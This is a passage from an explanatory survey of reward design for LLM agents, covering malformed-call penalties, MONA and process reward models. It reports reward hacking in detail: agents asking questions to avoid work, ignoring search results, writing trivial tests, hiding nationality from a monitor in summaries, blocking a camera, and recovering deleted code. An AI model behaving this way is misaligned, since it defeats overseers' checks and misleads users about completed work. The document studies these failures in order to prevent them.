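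A penalty should distinguish an invalid attempt from a genuine one that fails. In *Arctic-SWE*, Liu, Wang and colleagues (2026) trained agents to repair software, giving 1 for a repair that passed the tests, 0 for a genuine attempt that ran out of turns and −1 for a malformed tool call. They argue that a score of 0 would penalise malformed output too little. This matters more if the developer also penalises length. Suppose the length penalty grows evenly to 0.2 over the full budget of 100 turns. A genuine attempt that runs out of turns then scores −0.2, while one that ends with a malformed call on the second turn scores −0.004 unless the call carries its own penalty.

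Such a penalty only works if the program detects the broken call. In many training systems, a parser repairs small formatting mistakes before the tool runs, so the agent can earn full reward for a call it wrote incorrectly. Liu and colleagues first checked the repaired calls and missed 6 of 13 kinds of malformed turn. On a small set of tasks, the success rate rose to about 74.5%, then began to collapse amid formatting problems. Checking the model's raw output as well prevented the collapse.

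Training can also fail when an agent that makes a malformed call receives an error message and is allowed to continue. In *SynPlanResearch-R1* (2026), small search agents trained this way often collapsed after about 40 training steps and sent large numbers of malformed calls. The researchers then ended any attempt that contained a malformed call and treated it as a format violation.

The argument against penalizing tool errors is that a model still learning to use tools will make many of them and may respond by avoiding tools. *rStar2-Agent* therefore gives no separate penalty for tool errors. It generates 32 attempts at each problem and trains on 16, choosing successes with fewer tool errors more often but sampling failures evenly. A failed attempt with a broken call still counts as a failure and is as likely to be sampled as any other, so the agent can't avoid a bad score by making a broken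 call.

### Questions asked to avoid risky edits

Composer also learned to ask clarifying questions when an edit was risky, because it would not lose reward for code it had not written. Some of these questions are useful, since Cursor wants the agent to ask when a request is ambiguous and to avoid editing too eagerly. But because of a quirk in the reward, the incentive to ask never reversed, and without intervention the share of responses with edits would have fallen steeply. Cursor changed the reward to stabilise the editing rate, but did not publish the new formula.

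Under the same illustrative reward, an agent could keep asking questions instead of editing. A risky edit with a 40% chance of success earns −0.2 on average, while a question earns 0. If the user's answer raises the chance to 70%, the edit becomes worth 0.4 and the agent should make it. If the answer doesn't help, asking again still earns more than editing, and this remains true after each unhelpful answer. Scoring every conversation without an edit as −1 would stop this, but the agent would then score higher by changing code for a user who only asked for an explanation. Cursor separately tests whether Composer leaves code alone in response to such requests.

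Cursor had used the incentive to hold back on purpose in an earlier product. Tab suggests a programmer's next change, and the programmer can accept or ignore it. Jackson, Kravtsov and Jain (2025), in *Improving Cursor Tab with online RL*, illustrate its reward with 0.75 for an accepted suggestion, −0.25 for a rejected one and 0 for showing nothing. The average reward for a suggestion with acceptance probability $p$ is

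$$0.75p - 0.25(1-p) = p - 0.25,$$

so the model should stay silent when $p$ is below 25%. The real reward was more complicated. The new model made 21% fewer suggestions, with a 28% higher acceptance rate. If it had the same number of opportunities, the total number accepted rose by only about 1% ($0.79 \times 1.28 \approx 1.01$), and most of the benefit came from fewer interruptions. That is a good result for a tool nobody has asked to speak. An agent with a task to complete can't meet its user's request by staying silent.

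Some researchers reward questions for the information they bring. On software tasks, *Asking What Matters* (2026) lowers the reward for generic questions and questions the task description already answers. *When and How Should an Agent Clarify?* (2026) rewards each question's information gain as well as the final answer. *InfoPO* (2026) tests whether an agent can collect reward by asking "Could you tell me more?" and getting a long reply that contains nothing the task needs. These designs discourage empty questions, but a booking agent could still ask a relevant question about luggage to put off a difficult search, so it also needs a reason to act on the answer.

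### Tool calls whose results go unused

A search agent can earn the format part of its reward by making a valid tool call and ignoring the results. *Proof-of-Use* (Ma, Huang and colleagues, 2025) calls this tool-call hacking. The usual reward for such agents checks the format and the final answer, so an agent that already knows the answer, or guesses it correctly, can pass both checks without using what the search returned. This differs from lying about a failed call because the search works and the answer may be right.

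The researchers retrained an existing agent, DeepResearcher, with this kind of reward and a wider choice of tools. After retraining, 94.6% of its calls were web searches and 3.2% opened and read web pages. The variety of tools it used had collapsed, but these figures alone don't show that it ignored the search results. To test this more directly, the researchers replaced the text of tool results with the word "content". In the published example, DeepResearcher wrote that it had found the information and moved on. Ma and colleagues say they saw this pattern consistently, but give no rate.

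Their method requires the agent to state after every tool result whether it was helpful and, if so, to cite the passages by number. The reward for a correctly formatted attempt is

$$R = \frac{R_{\text{cite}} + R_{\text{pt}} + R_a}{3},$$

and a badly formatted attempt gets −1.

The citation reward, $R_{\text{cite}}$, averages a score of 1 for each valid statement and −1 for each invalid one. This reward alone would be easy to exploit, because any real passage number counts as a valid citation, whether or not the agent used the passage. The perturbation reward, $R_{\text{pt}}$, tests whether the statement depends on the evidence. If the agent called a result helpful, the program replaces the cited passages with unrelated text and remeasures the probability that the agent says "helpful". A fall from 0.9 to 0.2 gives a reward of 0.7, and no change gives 0. If the agent called the result unhelpful,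 the program inserts a relevant-looking passage and rewards a rise in that probability.

The answer reward, $R_a$, at first depends mainly on a judging model's score for whether the cited evidence supports the answer. As accuracy improves, it depends more on whether the answer is correct. Without the support score, training became unstable and often collapsed.

Ma and colleagues' trained 7-billion-parameter agent beat the retrained DeepResearcher on all seven question sets, by 4.2 to 10.6 points according to a judging model and by 0.6 to 7.6 points on word overlap with the reference answers. Adding a useless tool also lowered its score less on a set of biomedical questions, from 45.6 to 43.9, compared with a drop from 38.9 to 31.8 for the original two-tool DeepResearcher. The rewards may not account for the whole difference, because the agent had first learned to imitate attempts written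 by GPT-5, but imitation alone did much worse than the full method.

The perturbation reward depends on the agent's statement about the evidence, not its answer, so an agent could learn to judge passages accurately and still answer from memory. The support score makes this harder, but its weight shrinks during training. *Making Every Tool Call Count* (2026) applies a related idea to agents that also work with images, rewarding tool calls for the evidence they contribute.

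### Whether users expose the hacks

Jackson and colleagues accept that training on live users creates more opportunities for reward hacking, but argue that hacks are more likely to be caught. A model that cheats in a simulation gets a higher score, whereas real users want their work done and will object, so each hack is reported like a bug. Jackson and colleagues also argue that if the reward truly captures what users want, raising it must produce a better model.

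That condition assumes away most of the problem, and Composer's own hacks did not meet it. A user would probably notice that a broken tool call had left the work undone, but Cursor discarded those examples, so the user's annoyance could not lower the reward. A clarifying question is harder to object to because it seems careful. Cursor caught that hack by monitoring how often the agent edited code, not through user complaints.

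If an agent is scored only on the edits it makes, its score can rise when it avoids work. Suppose 100 users request changes, 60 of them easy and 40 hard. The agent's edits survive in 90% of the easy cases and 40% of the hard ones, so 70 edits survive. If it asks questions in all the hard cases and never makes those edits, 54 of its 60 edits survive. The survival rate rises from 70% to 90%, but 16 fewer users get a change they keep. A developer would need to count completed requests as well as surviving edits to see this loss.

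Monitoring has also exposed hacks in training tasks that involved no users. Cursor found that Composer 2.5, a later model, was solving artificial tasks by recovering deleted code from leftover files. User feedback is most useful for catching failures that users can see and whose consequences show up in the training data. Cursor expects this feedback to become less frequent but clearer as its agents take on longer tasks, because users will judge a complete result instead of a single edit. That should make it harder for an agent to hide unfinished work by asking a question, but users may still accept a finished program without noticing its mistakes.

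## Optimising each step only for an overseer's approval

Approval of single steps can also work as a safeguard, but only if an overseer (a person or a model) judges each action before it takes effect and training doesn't credit the action with any later reward. Google DeepMind's version is called MONA (Myopic Optimization with Non-myopic Approval). The optimization is myopic, or short-sighted, because training optimises one step at a time. The foresight comes from the overseer, who judges how useful each step will be for the rest of the task.

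*MONA* (Farquhar, Varma and colleagues, 2025) targets multi-step reward hacking, which it defines as an undesired strategy that needs at least two steps to earn a high return. Suppose the booking agent first summarises the user's request, and the overseer later judges the flight against that summary. If the agent writes only "wants to fly to Lisbon", almost any flight will fit. The vague summary earns nothing by itself, and an unsuitable flight would fail against a full summary, but together they get a bad booking approved.

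### From approval-directed agents to MONA

Christiano proposed approval-directed agents in 2014. In Arbital's *Approval directed agents*, a copy of the proposal, an agent called Arthur estimates how highly an overseer called Hugh would rate each possible action if Hugh thought about it for a long time. Arthur then takes the action with the highest expected rating. In chess, Arthur would play the moves that Hugh thinks are good, even if other moves were better.

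Christiano expected such a system to fail mildly. If Hugh rated actions carelessly, Arthur would do careless work but would not aggressively pursue a distorted version of Hugh's goals. The drawback is that Arthur acts only on ideas that look good to both of them, so the weaker judge limits Arthur's performance. Hugh can raise that limit by thinking longer or using assistants and computers.

Christiano also explained why Hugh should rate Arthur's actions by what Arthur knew beforehand. Suppose Arthur thinks a bridge has a 1% chance of collapsing and believes that Hugh knows whether it will. If Hugh gives a score of 1 to the action that is actually best and 0 to all others, Arthur expects a score of 0.99 for driving across and takes the risk. Hugh can prevent this by approving of crossing only if Arthur knows the bridge is safe, or by penalising a collapse far more than excessive caution.

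Stuhlmüller and Byun, of the research organisation Ought, argued more broadly for judging a system by how it works instead of what it achieves. Ought's *Supervise Process, not Outcomes* defines a process-based system as one built from tasks that people can understand, with direct supervision of each reasoning step. In Ought's *The spectrum* (2022), their example is a system that advises on business decisions. Training it on profits favours decisions that look good in hindsight, while training it on a supervisor's judgement favours decisions that look good in foresight. The second approach works even when results take decades to arrive, and it leaves no outcome measure to game. But Stuhlmüller and Byun expected strong pressure to abandon it, because once developers can measure overall success, they can nearly always improve the score by tuning every component to it. People can then no longer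 check the components separately.

In a comment on Farquhar, Lindner and Shah's post *MONA: Managed Myopia with Approval Feedback* (2025), Shah traces the idea to Christiano, partly through Uesato. The term "process supervision" has since changed its meaning. In a 2025 podcast interview, Lindner told Filan that people now usually use it to mean rewarding individual steps while still training on the sum of those rewards. Training on the sum removes the safeguard, because each step is then also optimised for the rewards of later steps.

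### Why setting up a later hack stops paying

Under MONA, the best action $a$ in situation $s_t$ is the one that maximises

$$r^{I}(s_t, a) + r^{A}(s_t, a).$$

Here $r^{I}$ is the immediate reward and $r^{A}$ is the overseer's forecast of how much the action will help with the rest of the task. Later rewards don't count, which is equivalent to setting the discount $\gamma$ to 0. The agent still carries out whole tasks during training. A program then cuts each attempt into one-step episodes, adds the approval to each step's reward, and runs a standard learning algorithm. The agent can still learn to work towards a distant goal because the overseer approves of steps that help reach it, such as a fare search that makes a booking possible. It also has no reason to pad the conversation for the sake of later scores.

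The effect is easiest to see with invented approval scores for the two summaries.

| The agent's summary | Approval for the summary | Approval for the flight that follows | Summary's credit in ordinary training | Summary's credit under MONA |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Full | 0.8 | 0.5 | 1.3 | 0.8 |
| Vague | 0.6 | 1.0 | 1.6 | 0.6 |

The overseer gives the same scores in both kinds of training and prefers the full summary. Ordinary training nevertheless makes vague summaries more common, because it also credits summaries with later approval, which vague ones make easy to get. Under MONA, the 1.0 goes only to the step that proposes the flight, so training favours full summaries. This works as long as the overseer likes the vague summary slightly less, even if it doesn't detect the trick or know why a vague summary is dangerous.

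If the overseer scored both summaries equally, MONA would not favour either, and the agent's choice would depend on what the model already tended to write. If the overseer preferred the vague summary, perhaps because it was quicker to read, MONA would train the agent to write it, which would accidentally set up the hack.

Farquhar and colleagues prove the underlying point with a causal diagram. An agent has an incentive to control something if its action can affect a reward through that thing and training counts the reward towards the action. In ordinary training, this incentive extends to every later situation and reward. Under MONA, it is limited to the present situation and reward, but that reward includes the overseer's approval, so the agent still has an incentive to mislead the overseer about the step it is proposing now.

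Optimising each step only for approval therefore doesn't prevent a hack that fits within one step. If the agent says that a fare includes luggage when it doesn't, and the overseer believes this, the false statement earns high approval. Flattery in a single reply can earn approval in the same way. Lindner described ordinary training on human feedback as already a kind of MONA, because developers typically optimise one response at a time. Baldo and colleagues trained their counselling model this way in their main experiment, and its replies were still full of stock habits.

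Farquhar and colleagues consider the method progress because they expect hacks within one step to be easier to detect and less harmful. An agent has fewer ways to undermine its evaluation in a single step. Over many steps, it can reach situations that people have never seen and cannot judge.

### A forecast before the action or a reaction after it

An overseer's approval and a user's mood can both be used to score a single step, but the mood is an effect of the step. If the agent falsely tells the user that only one seat is left at this price, the user may be relieved to get it, and a mood score would then reward the lie. An overseer who can see the search results could reject the message before the user reads it. Setting $\gamma$ to 0 while keeping the mood score would stop crediting the lie for the user's mood in later turns, but the lie would still get credit for the relief in the next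 reply.

A model that predicts users' reactions, such as Meta's predictor of heart reactions, falls between the two. It scores a reply before the user sees it, but it predicts whether the user will like the reply, not whether it will help.

Farquhar and colleagues require that approval never depend on observing an action's results. This rules out step scores calculated from finished attempts, including those of Choudhury's household agent. In the comments on Farquhar and colleagues' post, Shah suggests a small exception for agents that operate a computer. The overseer could see the screen immediately after a click, which would catch simple errors such as opening the wrong link. But when an agent is in conversation, the user's reply appears next, so the same exception would allow the user's mood to affect the score again.

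### Three experiments

Farquhar and colleagues compared MONA with ordinary reinforcement learning in three environments. They kept the supervision the same and varied whether later rewards counted towards earlier steps.

In the first environment, a Gemini 1.5 Flash model wrote ten tests for a programming problem and then a program to pass them. A second copy of the model rated whether the tests were valid and correct, but it was not instructed to check whether they covered the whole problem. The reward for the program was the fraction of the agent's own tests that it passed, minus 0.002 for each character of code. This deduction was typically between 0.2 and 1.0, so the agent could gain a lot of reward by writing tests that a very short program could pass. The researchers told the agent to act as a bad programmer, because the model was otherwise too good at these problems to improve.

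After about 500 training steps, the ordinary agent usually wrote the same trivial test ten times. When asked for a program to sort a list, it tested only a list already in order, and its program returned the list unchanged. The MONA agent's program sorted the list. Over ten runs of each method, the ordinary agents earned more reward, but the MONA agents did better on tests that neither had seen. The MONA agents had also tried writing trivial tests, but training did not reinforce this.

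Filan asked why MONA discouraged trivial tests, since they are just as correct as thorough ones. Lindner replied that the rating model probably preferred thorough tests somewhat, even though nobody had asked it to. The team did not try a rater that judged only correctness, so the result may depend on this preference. The agents also sometimes hacked the reward within a single step by writing a program with a separate hard-coded answer for each test. The deduction for length removed the advantage of doing this, but MONA alone would not have prevented it.

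The second environment tested whether an agent would get round a monitor. The agent summarised an invented loan application without mentioning the applicant's nationality, then accepted or rejected the applicant after reading only the summary. The monitor penalised any reference to nationality. The researchers built the data so that nationality matched the rewarded decision every time, while the applicant's finances matched it only 70% of the time. The agent earned 1 for the rewarded decision and −1 for the other, so the best average score without using nationality was $0.7 - 0.3 = 0.4$.

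The ordinary agent scored far above 0.4 and almost never triggered the monitor, because its summaries conveyed nationality indirectly. When the researchers changed only the nationality in each application, its performance dropped sharply. The MONA agent scored about 0.4, and the same change did not affect its performance.

The monitor probably had little to do with the agent conveying nationality indirectly. In one run, the researchers accidentally rewarded references to nationality instead of penalising them, and the ordinary agent still conveyed it indirectly. They suspect the model was already reluctant to mention nationality. The experiment therefore shows that later rewards can teach an agent to pass itself hidden information, but it is weaker evidence that a monitor's penalties cause the hiding.

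The third environment was a four-by-four grid with two boxes, a hole and a camera. The agent earned 1 for each box it pushed into the hole and lost 0.01 per move. The designers wanted it to push in one box, and the attempt ended when the camera detected this. An agent that first blocked the camera with one box could push in both. The researchers calculated the overseer's approval from how promising each position was for a policy that did the task as intended.

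With this approval, an agent trained on one step at a time never learned to block the camera, while agents trained to look further ahead did. When the researchers added random errors to the approval, the agent had to look further ahead to complete the task reliably. Even with large errors, some horizons were long enough for good performance and short enough to avoid the hack. A neural network that started out blocking the camera every time stopped doing so when trained with MONA, so the method can remove the hack as well as keep an agent from discovering it.

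These demonstrations are small. The two language tasks had only two steps each, and the researchers designed all three environments to make the hack easy to find and recognise. They also built a fourth environment, where two agents bid against each other in repeated auctions. They expected ordinary training to produce collusion, but the agents only experimented with it before settling into the same bidding as under MONA. Lindner said the team had hoped for more realistic demonstrations, but reinforcement learning over several turns was still hard to get working when they began.

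### Approval that depends on results

MONA stops preventing this reward hacking if the approval depends on the later reward. Farquhar and colleagues showed this by having a fixed copy of the model read each loan summary and make the decision, then giving the summary the reward for that decision. Although training still treated each step separately, the hack returned because the agent learned to convey nationality in a way that influenced the fixed model.

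Farquhar and colleagues list six ways to produce approval, ordered roughly from safest to least safe. The table shows each one applied to a turn proposed by the booking agent.

| How the overseer scores the turn | What training can reward |
|---|---|
| Predicts whether it would help if the overseer completed the booking | Only steps that the overseer could build on |
| Predicts how useful it will be if the agent continues | Steps whose value the overseer can see |
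| Asks a stronger forecaster, such as a prediction market | Also hacks that the forecaster expects to succeed |
| Completes the booking in a simulation and uses the result | Also steps that lead the overseer to finish a hack unknowingly |
| Lets the agent complete it in a simulation and uses the result | Most hacks, except those that need details missing from the simulation |
| Lets the agent complete it for real and uses the result | Everything that ordinary training rewards |

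The main experiments used the second kind. A prediction market can be unsafe even though it only makes forecasts, because traders would bet on a high score whether or not the agent deserved it. In the loan task, they might notice the hidden information and correctly predict a high reward. The overseer would then approve of the summary without knowing why it was so promising.

In practice, developers would usually train a model to supply the approval. Heath (2026), in *Extending MONA in Camera Dropbox*, tried this on the grid. One classifier estimated the probability that an action belonged to the intended behaviour, and another the probability that it belonged to the hack. The approval was the difference between the two probabilities.

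| Training | Hacked the camera | Behaved as intended |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary reinforcement learning | 91.5% | 7.7% |
| MONA with perfect approval | 0.0% | 99.9% |
| MONA with learned approval, best run | 0.0% | 11.9% |

The first two rows come from data that the original team released, so they confirm the published result without repeating the neural network training. In the last row, intended behaviour is 88 percentage points lower than with perfect approval. But that agent trained for only 1,536 steps, compared with about a million in the original experiments, which may explain much of the drop. An agent that rarely completes the task also has little opportunity to hack it, so the zero in that row is weak evidence of safety. Heath accepts both limits, and ran most settings only once.

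Heath's classifiers learned from sampled attempts, so the approval depended partly on past outcomes, but Heath did not score actions by playing out what followed, as in the loan experiment with the fixed model. One of the classifiers also needed examples of the hack, which a developer would have only after recognising it. MONA is attractive mainly because it should work against hacks that nobody has recognised.

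### Plans the overseer cannot foresee

An agent trained only on approval will miss good plans that its overseer does not understand. Farquhar and colleagues cite move 37 in AlphaGo's second game against the Go champion Lee Sedol in 2016, which looked like a blunder at first but turned out to be brilliant. An overseer would probably not have approved it in advance. Filan was less sure, because Lee and the commentators took the move seriously once they saw it. Lindner agreed that people can judge moves better than they can invent them, and thought an agent could therefore become considerably better than its overseers.

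There is a mathematical reason for some optimism. Suppose the overseer scores an action by the return to expect if an expert took over immediately afterwards. The agent then chooses

$$\pi_{\text{MONA}}(s) = \arg\max_a Q_{\text{expert}}(s,a),$$

where $Q_{\text{expert}}(s,a)$ is the expected return from taking action $a$ and letting the expert finish. Making this choice at every step gives a return at least as high as the expert's own. The guarantee covers only the reward that the designer wrote down, though. If that reward is flawed and the expert would exploit the flaw, the agent will learn to exploit it as well.

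Byrnes (2023), in *Thoughts on "Process-Based Supervision"*, expects this kind of training to make advanced systems much less capable. An agent trained this way writes an email as if only its boss's opinion of the draft mattered and the world would end when it pressed "send". Late in a long project, judging whether a step is sensible can require knowing almost the entire history of the project, so a proper audit might take as much work as repeating it. Byrnes also expects the agent's explanations to become gradually more persuasive and less honest wherever the auditor can't check them.

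Byrnes nevertheless accepts that the method stops training from reinforcing harmful behaviour for its real-world results. The remaining worry is that the agent might develop long-term goals anyway, because caring about the future could help it predict what an overseer will approve. Farquhar and colleagues agree that MONA doesn't guarantee against this, since it removes a reason for training to produce long-term schemes but a model could acquire long-term goals in some other way.

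An overseer's own forecast can also mislead. Filan, drawing on an earlier argument by Ngo, describes an overseer who foresees a pleasing result but not the bad means that will produce it. For instance, an overseer might foresee that a message about the last available seat will get the user to pay, without noticing that the message is false. An overseer who foresaw nothing would have no reason to favour the message, and one who understood everything would reject it. Lindner thought such partial foresight less likely than either extreme, but agreed that it could occur with prediction markets.

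### The cost of approval and the size of a step

Checking the finished booking takes one judgement per conversation, while step-by-step approval takes one per agent turn, or thirty for a conversation with thirty agent turns. Lindner expected this extra judging to outweigh any computing saved by training on single steps, although early approval may also help an agent find good first moves sooner. The overseer need not always be an expert. In the programming task, the rater only had to check individual tests, which Shah thought a less capable model could have done. But if a developer trains a model to imitate scarce expert judgements, the agent can exploit that model's errors within a single step.

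The developer also has to decide what counts as one step. Larger steps give the agent more freedom to find good solutions, but also more room for hacks that MONA cannot prevent. Lindner advises using the largest step in which the agent could not cause catastrophic harm or set up a plan that people could not undo. Farquhar and colleagues add that the overseer must be able to judge the step accurately. For the booking agent, one message or one payment request might qualify. If a step included the summary, the search and the proposed flight, the agent could write a vague summary and exploit it within the same step. Letting the agent look a few steps ahead is a possible compromise, but its effects can be erratic. In a small example by Farquhar and colleagues, an agent that considered one step earned 91, while an agent that considered two earned −91.

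Farquhar and colleagues did not recommend MONA for the systems of early 2025. They preferred to monitor agents and correct the reward whenever they found a hack, and Shah wrote that there was not much serious reward hacking at the time. The cheating rates Gray Swan measured in late 2026 weaken that reasoning, although they don't show how much of the cheating was set up in earlier steps.

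## Tying step rewards to success on the whole task

MONA keeps later results out of each step's credit. Other methods use a check on the finished task to limit what an agent can gain from its step scores. They lose MONA's protection against hacks that an agent sets up in one step and benefits from in another. However, they can stop a pleasant but useless conversation from scoring higher than a completed booking.

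### DeepSeek's case against PRMs

*DeepSeek-R1* (2025), DeepSeek's account of training a reasoning model with outcome rewards, lists process reward models (PRMs) among its unsuccessful attempts and gives three reasons. Individual steps are hard to define in general reasoning. Their correctness is also hard to judge, because automatic labels may be poor and human labels do not scale. Finally, a learned PRM "inevitably leads to reward hacking", and retraining it takes computing power and complicates training. DeepSeek found PRMs useful for ranking finished answers and guiding searches, but in large-scale reinforcement learning the benefit did not justify the extra computation. It added that its failures did not prove the approach unworkable.

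DeepSeek based rewards on fixed rules and on a language model that compared each answer with a known one. Both resisted reward hacking when answers were short and well defined. Comparing answers this way did not work well for open-ended writing, where people disagree about what is correct.

Later work has weakened the first two objections more than the third. Steps are easier to define for agents than in mathematics because each turn or tool call can count as one. Several methods now train step scorers without human step labels, although the resulting scores may be only weakly related to success on the task. In *SWE-Shepherd* (2026), which scores the steps of coding agents, the average step reward was 0.489 on tasks the agent resolved and 0.482 on tasks it did not.

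Reward hacking is still common. When Gadetsky and colleagues retrained their human-labelled PRM on labels from their better scorer, the policy stopped giving nearly empty answers but then learned to put its whole solution into one long step. PURE's remedy is to check the answers to 10% of problems, but training still collapsed at step 365 when Cheng and colleagues doubled the step rewards.

"Inevitably" now looks too strong, because some later training runs finished without obvious hacking. But the four designs below were used to train models with at most 8 billion parameters, while DeepSeek's largest had 671 billion, so they do not show that a PRM would be worth the resources it requires at that scale.

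### Using step scores only when every attempt fails

Many of these systems use GRPO, an algorithm that samples several attempts at the same problem and compares each one's reward with the group average. If every attempt gets the same reward, the differences are all zero and the model learns nothing from the reward. With eight attempts and a 5% chance of success on each, this happens about 66% of the time. In *VeriGate*, Agrawal, Liu and Huang (2026) found that a 1.5-billion-parameter model failed every attempt on 45.6% of the problems in MATH before training, and on 39.9% after one pass through the data.

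VeriGate uses a PRM only on these problems. If some attempts succeed and others fail, training relies on the answer check alone. If all succeed, the model learns nothing from the problem, as before. If all fail, each step is credited with its own PRM score plus those of all later steps in the same attempt:

$$c_{i,j} = \sum_{k=j}^{n_i} p_{i,k}, \qquad A_{i,j} = \frac{c_{i,j} - \bar{c}}{\sigma_c}.$$

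Here $p_{i,k}$ is the PRM's score for step $k$ of attempt $i$, and $n_i$ is the number of steps in that attempt. The advantage $A_{i,j}$ compares the total with the average $\bar{c}$ over all steps in the group, and $\sigma_c$ is the standard deviation.

The table averages the 1.5-billion-parameter model's accuracy over six mathematics benchmarks.

| Reward used in training | Average accuracy |
|---|---|
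| Answer check only | 24.8% |
| PRM score for the whole solution, no answer check | 10.0% |
| PRM score for the whole solution, only when every attempt fails | 26.7% |
| VeriGate's step scores, no answer check | 21.7% |
| VeriGate | 27.8% |

Restricting the PRM to failed groups mattered far more than how its scores were combined. The paper's reported gain of about 20% over the answer check is an average of relative gains. The gain is 3.0 percentage points, and about 70% of it comes from one benchmark, AMC. A 7-billion-parameter model gained 1.6 points. Agrawal and colleagues also tried adding the answer check to the step scores on every problem, but giving the check more weight did not consistently improve results.

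A second PRM also scored the trained models' answers. The model trained on whole-solution scores averaged 0.51 from the PRM used in training but 0.03 from the second one. VeriGate's model averaged 0.20 and 0.14, which suggests that it exploited the first PRM's quirks less. However, only 1.6% of the VeriGate model's answers were correct in this comparison, compared with 1.7% for the other model.

The paper proves that a habit gains nothing if it raises all the totals $c_{i,j}$ in a group by the same amount, or multiplies them all by the same positive number. The proof does not cover habits that add steps. Suppose the booking agent fails twice, once after three turns and once after eight, and every turn scores 0.5. The totals are 1.5, 1.0 and 0.5 in the short conversation, and fall from 4.0 to 0.5 in the long one. The average of all these totals is 1.9, so training discourages every turn of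 the short conversation and encourages the first five turns of the long one.

VeriGate limits this incentive to requests on which every attempt fails. But if the step score measures the user's mood, the agent would learn to keep the user happy and prolong the conversation on the hardest requests, without completing them. Agrawal and colleagues tested the method only on mathematics. It also needs several attempts at the same task, so a travel company would have to train with a user simulator.

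### Lowering every step reward after a failure

Xu, Li and colleagues (2025), in *Hybrid Reward Normalization for Process-Supervised Non-Verifiable Agentic Tasks*, worked with agents that answer questions by searching Wikipedia. The searches are "non-verifiable" because nobody has a list of correct queries, but the final answer can be checked for an exact match with the known answer.

Their method, Principle Process Reward or PPR, uses an 8-billion-parameter model to grade each turn. The grading principles include whether the query was a good one and whether the agent correctly used what it had found. The grade $p_t$ is the share of the available points, from 0 to 1. A second component, ReNorm, then combines it with the outcome $S$, which is 1 for a correct answer and 0 for a wrong one:

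$$r_t = p_t + S - 1.$$

Each search turn earns at most zero in a failed attempt and at least zero in a successful one. The final turn, which gives the answer, earns $S$.

In one of the paper's examples, the question was whether King Diamond or Bob Marley came from Europe, and the agent searched for the word "query". The scorer gave the search 1 point out of 6. Because the agent still answered correctly, this useless search would earn about 0.17 under ReNorm, while a perfect search in a failed attempt would earn 0.

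In the booking example, with every mood score at 0.5, the totals are 2.0 for A (the three-turn booking), −3.5 for B (eight turns and no booking) and 4.5 for C (five turns of chat, then the booking). ReNorm therefore puts A above B but still rewards the delay in C. It also gives the agent a reason to give up early, because each extra turn of a failed attempt lowers the total by 0.5. An agent that needs three turns to make a booking would score higher on average by quitting on the first turn if its chance of success is below one in three. Xu and colleagues allowed their agents only two or three turns, which left little room for delaying or quitting early.

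The table gives average accuracy on seven sets of questions.

| Training | 3-billion-parameter agent | 7-billion-parameter agent |
|---|---|---|
| Best method with outcome rewards only | 32.7% | 38.1% |
| PPR's recipe with an ordinary Qwen3-8B as scorer | 32.9% | 34.9% |
| PPR | 37.5% | 40.0% |

On three of these sets, the smaller agent reached 49% with ReNorm, 45% when the researchers added all the step scores to the final reward, and 38% when they used the raw step scores. The way of combining scores therefore mattered, but it was not enough by itself, since the larger agent did worse with an ordinary model as scorer than with outcome rewards alone.

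PPR's own scorer was only slightly more accurate than the ordinary Qwen3-8B, classifying 61.3% of steps correctly in a roughly balanced test, compared with 59.0%. Xu and colleagues point instead to its reliability, as it almost always returned a grade in the required format, while the general-purpose models did so only 70–90% of the time. The scorer grades the agent's written reasoning as well as its searches, which conflicts with OpenAI's advice in September 2026 that automated graders should not see a model's reasoning.

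### Learning step rewards from whole attempts

A scorer can work out which steps matter by comparing successful attempts with failed ones. Liu, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Agentic Reinforcement Learning with Implicit Step Rewards*, call their version iStar. In each round, the agent makes eight attempts at a task and an outcome reward divides them into better and worse ones. A second language model, which serves as the PRM, learns to give the actions in the better attempts a higher probability and those in the worse attempts a lower one. It does so through direct preference optimization (DPO), a method of training on pairs of examples. The reward for action $a_t$ is then

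$$r_t = \beta \log \frac{\pi_{\phi}(a_t \mid h_t)}{\pi_{\text{old}}(a_t \mid h_t)},$$

where $h_t$ is everything up to that point, $\pi_{\phi}$ is the PRM, $\pi_{\text{old}}$ is the agent before the update and $\beta$ is a scaling factor. If successful shopping attempts usually include checking an item's size, the PRM will give that action a higher probability than the agent did, and the action earns a positive reward.

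The algorithm standardises these rewards across the group and adds them to a standardised reward for the whole attempt. Each action gets only its own step reward, so extra steps add nothing to the credit of earlier ones. The PRM also learns from the agent's latest behaviour in every round, which addresses part of DeepSeek's complaint about retraining. The method added little to the total computation, most of which went into generating the attempts.

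The researchers tested iStar in a simulated online shop (WebShop), a box-pushing puzzle (VisualSokoban) and role-played social situations (SOTOPIA). In SOTOPIA, a model rates how well the agent achieved a private goal, on a scale from 0 to 10. The SOTOPIA figures are for its harder situations.

| Test | Outcome reward only | With iStar |
|---|---|---|
| WebShop, success rate | 77.4% | 86.5% |
| VisualSokoban, success rate | 86.3% | 91.7% |
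| SOTOPIA, talking to a copy of itself | 7.92 | 8.06 |
| SOTOPIA, talking to GPT-4o | 6.68 | 7.16 |

The paper describes the SOTOPIA gains as 14% and 48%, but they are 0.14 and 0.48 points on a ten-point scale, or about 2% and 7%. The WebShop result is stronger, although another method of crediting steps reached 84.1% and the two methods' margins of error overlap. Attempts in WebShop and the puzzle became shorter during training while success rose, whereas padding would have made them longer.

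Liu and colleagues argue that credit for a step should depend on success in the whole task. iStar enforces this only loosely, because it adds the step's advantage to the whole attempt's advantage. An action with a step advantage of 1.2 in an attempt with an advantage of −0.5 has a total advantage of +0.7, so training reinforces it even though the attempt did worse than average.

An earlier version, *Online Process Reward Learning for Agentic Reinforcement Learning* (2025), called the method OPRL and claimed that its step rewards were potential-based shaping, which leaves the best policy unchanged. The main text of the 2026 version drops this claim. In the earlier proof, the step rewards of an attempt add up to the value that the outcome judge implicitly places on it, plus a constant, whereas ordinary shaping rewards cancel out. Even a perfectly trained PRM would therefore preserve only the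 judge's ranking of attempts, including any mistakes in it.

### Scoring each step by the chance of a first mistake

The three methods so far use an outcome signal while the policy trains. Zhang, Shan and colleagues (2026), in *Linking Process to Outcome*, build the connection into the PRM beforehand, so that training can go ahead without answer checks. Their conditional reward model estimates $h_t$, the probability that step $t$ is where a solution first goes irrecoverably wrong, given that all earlier steps were sound. The probability that a solution with $T$ steps ends correctly is then

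$$P = \prod_{t=1}^{T} (1 - h_t),$$

and the reward for each step is $r_t = \log(1 - h_t)$. The rewards add up to $\log P$. For three steps with $h$ at 0.1, 0.2 and 0.05, they are −0.11, −0.22 and −0.05, and $P$ is 0.68.

The PRM learns from solutions labelled with whether the final answer was right and where the first mistake occurred. Training raises $P$ for solutions with right answers. For those with wrong answers, it lowers $P$ and raises the probability of a first mistake at the labelled step.

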